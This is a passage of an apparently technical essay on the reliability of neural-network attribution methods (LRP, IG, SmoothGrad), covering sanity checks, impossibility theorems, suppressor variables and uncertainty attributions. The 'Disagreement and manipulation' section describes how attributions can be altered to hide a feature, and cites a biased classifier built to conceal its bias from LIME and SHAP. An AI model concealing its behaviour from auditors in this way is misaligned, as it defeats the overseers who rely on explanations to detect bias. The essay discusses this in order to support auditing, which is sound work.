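Negative relevance prevents the collapse. LRP-0 turns one unit of relevance at h₂ into (2, −1), so the difference grows to 4/3. LRP-γ, which Sixt and colleagues do not discuss, falls in between. In this layer, the difference shrinks to 2/3 with γ = 1 but grows slightly, to 1.05, with the γ = 0.2 that Bley and colleagues used in their benchmarks. This is only one small layer, so a deep network may behave differently, but the result suggests that a large γ carries some of the same risk.

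To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues sent two random relevance vectors back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and compared the directions of the results. The results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 under nearly all the modified propagation rules, including the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The exceptions were LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input. Setting α = 5 and β = 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16, but large values of α and β made the heatmaps noisy. IG is not affected because it averages ordinary gradients.

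Many users apply LRP-0 in the dense layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, but this combination helped only partly. On VGG-16, the top layers affected the heatmaps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 produced almost identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Both explanations were repeatable, and the rule conserves relevance, but a user could not learn from either why the network scored one animal higher than the other.

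Full convergence would make a covariance attribution useless, because the heatmap would have the same pattern whatever made the ensemble members' predictions differ. Suppose dropout acts only on the top layers, so that all members share the lower layers and the same limiting map c, scaled to sum to 1. A conserving rule then gives member m, with prediction y_m, the explanation y_m·c. The covariance matrix of these explanations is s²·ccᵀ, where s² is the variance of the predictions.

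### Why noise scores well

Several of LRP's inventors replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They found that the randomisation test ranks methods almost in the opposite order from tests that alter the image. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Several LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, Gradient × Input and IG on this test, although their heatmaps had changed less when the weights were randomised.

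Part of the conflict has been traced to the similarity measure. The structural similarity index (SSIM) includes the covariance between matching patches of two heatmaps. Independent noise has no covariance, so a method that returned random dots would get nearly the best possible score. The test therefore gives gradient methods better scores for being noisy.

The randomised network also keeps more of the original than one might expect. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake relevant. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of activations. A theorem in the paper shows that, under random weights, the smaller ones have at most about a 3 percent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the larger ones. In networks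 with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may leave the output largely unchanged, so a faithful explanation should also change little.

Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, highlighting the object that determined the label.

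*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), a medical study from a group with no evident stake in LRP, found a similar conflict between tests. It applied 12 methods, including IG but not LRP, to networks that classify electrocardiograms. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, produced heatmaps that kept some correlation with the originals even when every weight was random. But altering the 30 percent of data points that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced the network's performance to about chance, a larger drop than with any other method.

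Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check and reject it only as a way to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, but it is not a defence of the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The cat and dog heatmaps came from the same trained network, so what survives randomisation does not explain why they matched.

### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

IG passes the randomisation test, but Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, such as IG and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about a model's behaviour. The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

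The theorem concerns a user who sees an attribution and must choose between two hypotheses, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. It bounds the sum of the user's worst-case accuracies under the two hypotheses. A user who ignores the attribution and answers "raise" with probability p is right with probability p under one hypothesis and 1 − p under the other, so the sum is 1. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as the class of neural networks easily is, no decision rule based on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a higher sum.

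"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the ensemble calculations. It applies only to models that are sums of one-feature functions, and it requires each feature's attribution to depend only on that feature's function. IG also has this property.

Two functions of a single feature are enough to show the problem:

f(x) = x and g(x) = min(2x, 2 − x).

Both f and g equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a zero baseline, completeness requires an attribution of 1 at x = 1 for each. But raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9. Any rule that uses only the attribution to predict whether raising x will raise the output must give the same answer for both functions, so it is wrong about one of them. In a sum of such functions, swapping one for the other for any feature leaves every attribution unchanged.

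A ReLU network can compute g as 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(3x − 2), which allows a comparison with LRP at x = 1:

| Method | Attribution for f | Attribution for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-0, biases keep their share | 1 | −1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 1 |

LRP-0 distinguishes the functions because it leaves a relevance of 2 on the bias, so it is not complete over the features. If it assigned that 2 to the single feature instead, it would also give 1 for both functions. The theorem does not cover rules that leave relevance on biases, but this does not guarantee that their attributions are right. Two of the three LRP rules in the table give x a positive attribution for g even though raising x lowers the output.

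The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that IG misleads users about most trained networks. It also doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. It doesn't prove that explanation methods must disagree with one another, although Sarpong and Commey's summary suggests that it does. IG attributions still correctly show that f and g both rise by 1 between the baseline and the input. Evaluating g at 1 and 1.1 answers the local question directly, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general. They advise defining the task first, because repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform more complex attribution methods.

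### From predictions to uncertainty

The theorem is also relevant to uncertainty attributions, because completeness and linearity are the reasons to use IG in the covariance method. For example, one ensemble might have the members f and −f, and another g and −g. At x = 1, both have an s² of 1, and the covariance of IG explanations attributes all of it to x. At x = 1.1, s² is 1.21 in the first ensemble and 0.81 in the second. A user therefore can't learn from the attribution whether increasing x would make the model more certain.

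More elaborate summaries, such as the full covariance matrix, are also computed from the members' attributions, so they cannot contain information that those attributions lack. An uncertainty attribution based on IG is therefore poor evidence of how to change an input to reduce the model's uncertainty.

LRP-0 loses its advantage here too, because taking the variance removes the sign that distinguished the functions. It gives g and −g the attributions −1 and 1, whose variance is 1, the same as for f and −f. Adding the biases' share to the matrix as an extra feature leaves the marginal summary for x at 1 in the first ensemble but changes it to −1 in the second, where s² does fall as x rises.

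Complete attributions can still describe how much each feature contributes to the change in output between the baseline and the input, which is what completeness was designed for. If every member is a sum of one-feature functions, the diagonal entry for a feature is the variance, across members, of the effect of moving that feature from its baseline value to its input value, so the diagonal remains a reasonable guide to what data to collect. Feature flipping tests something similar because it replaces feature values instead of changing them slightly. Good flipping scores are therefore compatible with the theorem, but they don't show that the attributions are reliable for small changes.

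### Disagreement and manipulation

Arends and colleagues compared heatmaps that different methods produced for the same network and electrocardiogram. Correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low, and even among methods that use a baseline they ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. Some disagreement is legitimate, because a gradient and a difference from a baseline measure different things. The disagreement becomes a problem when a researcher can choose the heatmap that supports the explanation they prefer.

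Heatmaps also differ when a network is retrained. The study trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights. All performed well, but the average correlation between their heatmaps was only 0.52. Arends and colleagues relate this to implementation invariance, but that property does not quite apply here, because it concerns networks that compute the same function, and equally accurate networks may compute different ones. The covariance method uses such differences between the members of an ensemble to explain the ensemble's uncertainty.

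*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. When two features overlap as much as a house's size and its number of rooms, equally good models may rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next, so it cannot also be stable unless it leaves the two features unordered. The proof was checked in the language Lean and assumes only that such models exist. This instability arises when a model is retrained, so a deterministic explainer does not prevent it.

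Someone can also exploit this freedom on purpose. Suppose two columns of a table always contain the same value, and a model computes x₁ + x₂. Adding k·(x₁ − x₂) changes no prediction on real data, but it changes the attributions. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the IG attribution is (1, 1) for the original model. It becomes (0, 2) with k = −1, which hides the first feature, and (11, −9) with k = 10. Completeness holds in each case. If half the members of an ensemble use k = 10 and the other half use k = −10, s² is zero but the diagonal summary is 100 for each feature. The marginal summary is zero, so this particular trick does not affect it.

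Such attacks also work on realistic models. Sarpong and Commey report that attackers can produce arbitrary heatmaps while barely changing the prediction, and Sixt and colleagues cite a biased classifier built to hide its bias from LIME and SHAP. An auditor who receives a model from an interested party should therefore not treat a repeatable explanation as evidence of honesty.

### Features that only remove noise

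An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses small artificial problems in which the right answer is known. In one of them, the target Y and a feature X₂ are independent, and the other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The model X₁ + X₂ predicts Y perfectly because adding X₂ cancels the −X₂ in X₁. X₂ is called a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction although it carries no information about Y by itself.

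If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2, and IG with a zero baseline and LRP-0 both give the attributions −2 and 3. The larger attribution goes to X₂, which is unrelated to the target. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. A model may still need age to judge whether a blood pressure is unusual. A doctor who saw a high attribution for age could then wrongly conclude that the disease becomes more common with age.

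The model does use X₂, since setting it to zero while keeping X₁ fixed changes the output from 1 to −2. Knowing this may be enough for debugging the model. But in the real process X₁ changes along with X₂, so changing X₂ at its source would leave the output unchanged. Haufe and colleagues also list pixel flipping among the procedures that give importance to suppressors, so a good flipping score cannot rule out that an attribution has mistakenly given importance to one.

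Uncertainty attributions have the same problem. Suppose each member computes c·(X₁ + X₂) and c has a variance of 1 across the ensemble. At the same input, s² is 1, but the diagonal summary is 4 for X₁ and 9 for X₂, and the marginal summary is −2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂. Both summaries give the suppressor, X₂, the higher score. But the members disagree only about how strongly to scale a correct estimate of Y, so collecting more varied values of X₂ would be a poor response.

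### Repeatable, faithful and useful

A deterministic explainer run twice on a fixed ensemble gives the same attributions by definition. A more informative test of repeatability would train a second ensemble on the same data with new starting weights and compare the two uncertainty attributions for each input. The benchmark on seven datasets used only one deep ensemble per dataset, so it could not measure this. Averaging over members should make the attributions steadier than a single network's heatmap, but we can't infer how much steadier from the scores for repeated dropout runs.

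Testing whether an attribution is faithful requires a question whose answer can be checked. To test whether a method identifies the feature that makes the ensemble members disagree, researchers can withhold part of one feature's range from training, so they know which feature is responsible. To test whether it shows how uncertainty responds to a small change, they can make the change and recompute s². The method should also outperform the heatmap from an ensemble with random weights. For claims about the data rather than the model, the test also needs suppressor variables, because a method can pass a test that lacks them and still fail on ordinary medical records.

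Even a faithful heatmap may not be useful. If it highlights the T-wave, one of the bumps in an electrocardiogram, the highlighting could reflect the wave's height, shape or timing, and the reader cannot tell which. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians gave such heatmaps an average rating of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to 3.

A randomised trial could directly measure how useful uncertainty attributions are to doctors. One group would see the prediction and s², a second would also see the uncertainty attribution, and a third would unknowingly see another patient's attribution instead. The outcome would be whether the doctors referred the right cases to a colleague or ordered the measurement that resolved the doubt. If the second group did no better than the third, the heatmap would be making doctors more confident without giving them useful information.
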